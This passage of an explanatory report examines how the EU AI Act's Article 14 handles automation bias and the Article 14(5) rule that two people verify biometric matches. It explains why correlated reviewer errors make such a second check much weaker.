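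The EU's AI Act addresses overreliance more directly, since Article 14 obliges providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that this duty falls on providers, although the bias occurs in the organisations that use the systems and depends partly on how they arrange the work. Automation bias is also hard to prove, because often nobody knows what the right decision would have been. Blind re-review and seeded errors could provide some of the missing evidence, but it is much easier to show that reviewers are aware of the bias than to show that they catch enough errors.

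For certain biometric identification systems, such as those that match a face to a database, the Act also requires at least two competent people to separately verify and confirm a match before an organisation acts on it. Article 14(5), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, sets this rule and makes an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. Lawmakers have postponed the rules for this group of high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026.

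A second check adds much less protection if the two reviewers tend to err on the same cases. If each reviewer accepts 20% of false matches, both will accept 4% of them when their errors are independent, but 13.6% when their errors have a correlation of 0.6. Article 14(5) requires separate checks but doesn't require the two people to use different tools or evidence. One of them may be the person operating the system, according to the Act's explanatory text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. An organisation could therefore meet the requirement by having two people look at the same pair of photographs on the same screen, with the AI's similarity score beside the photographs.
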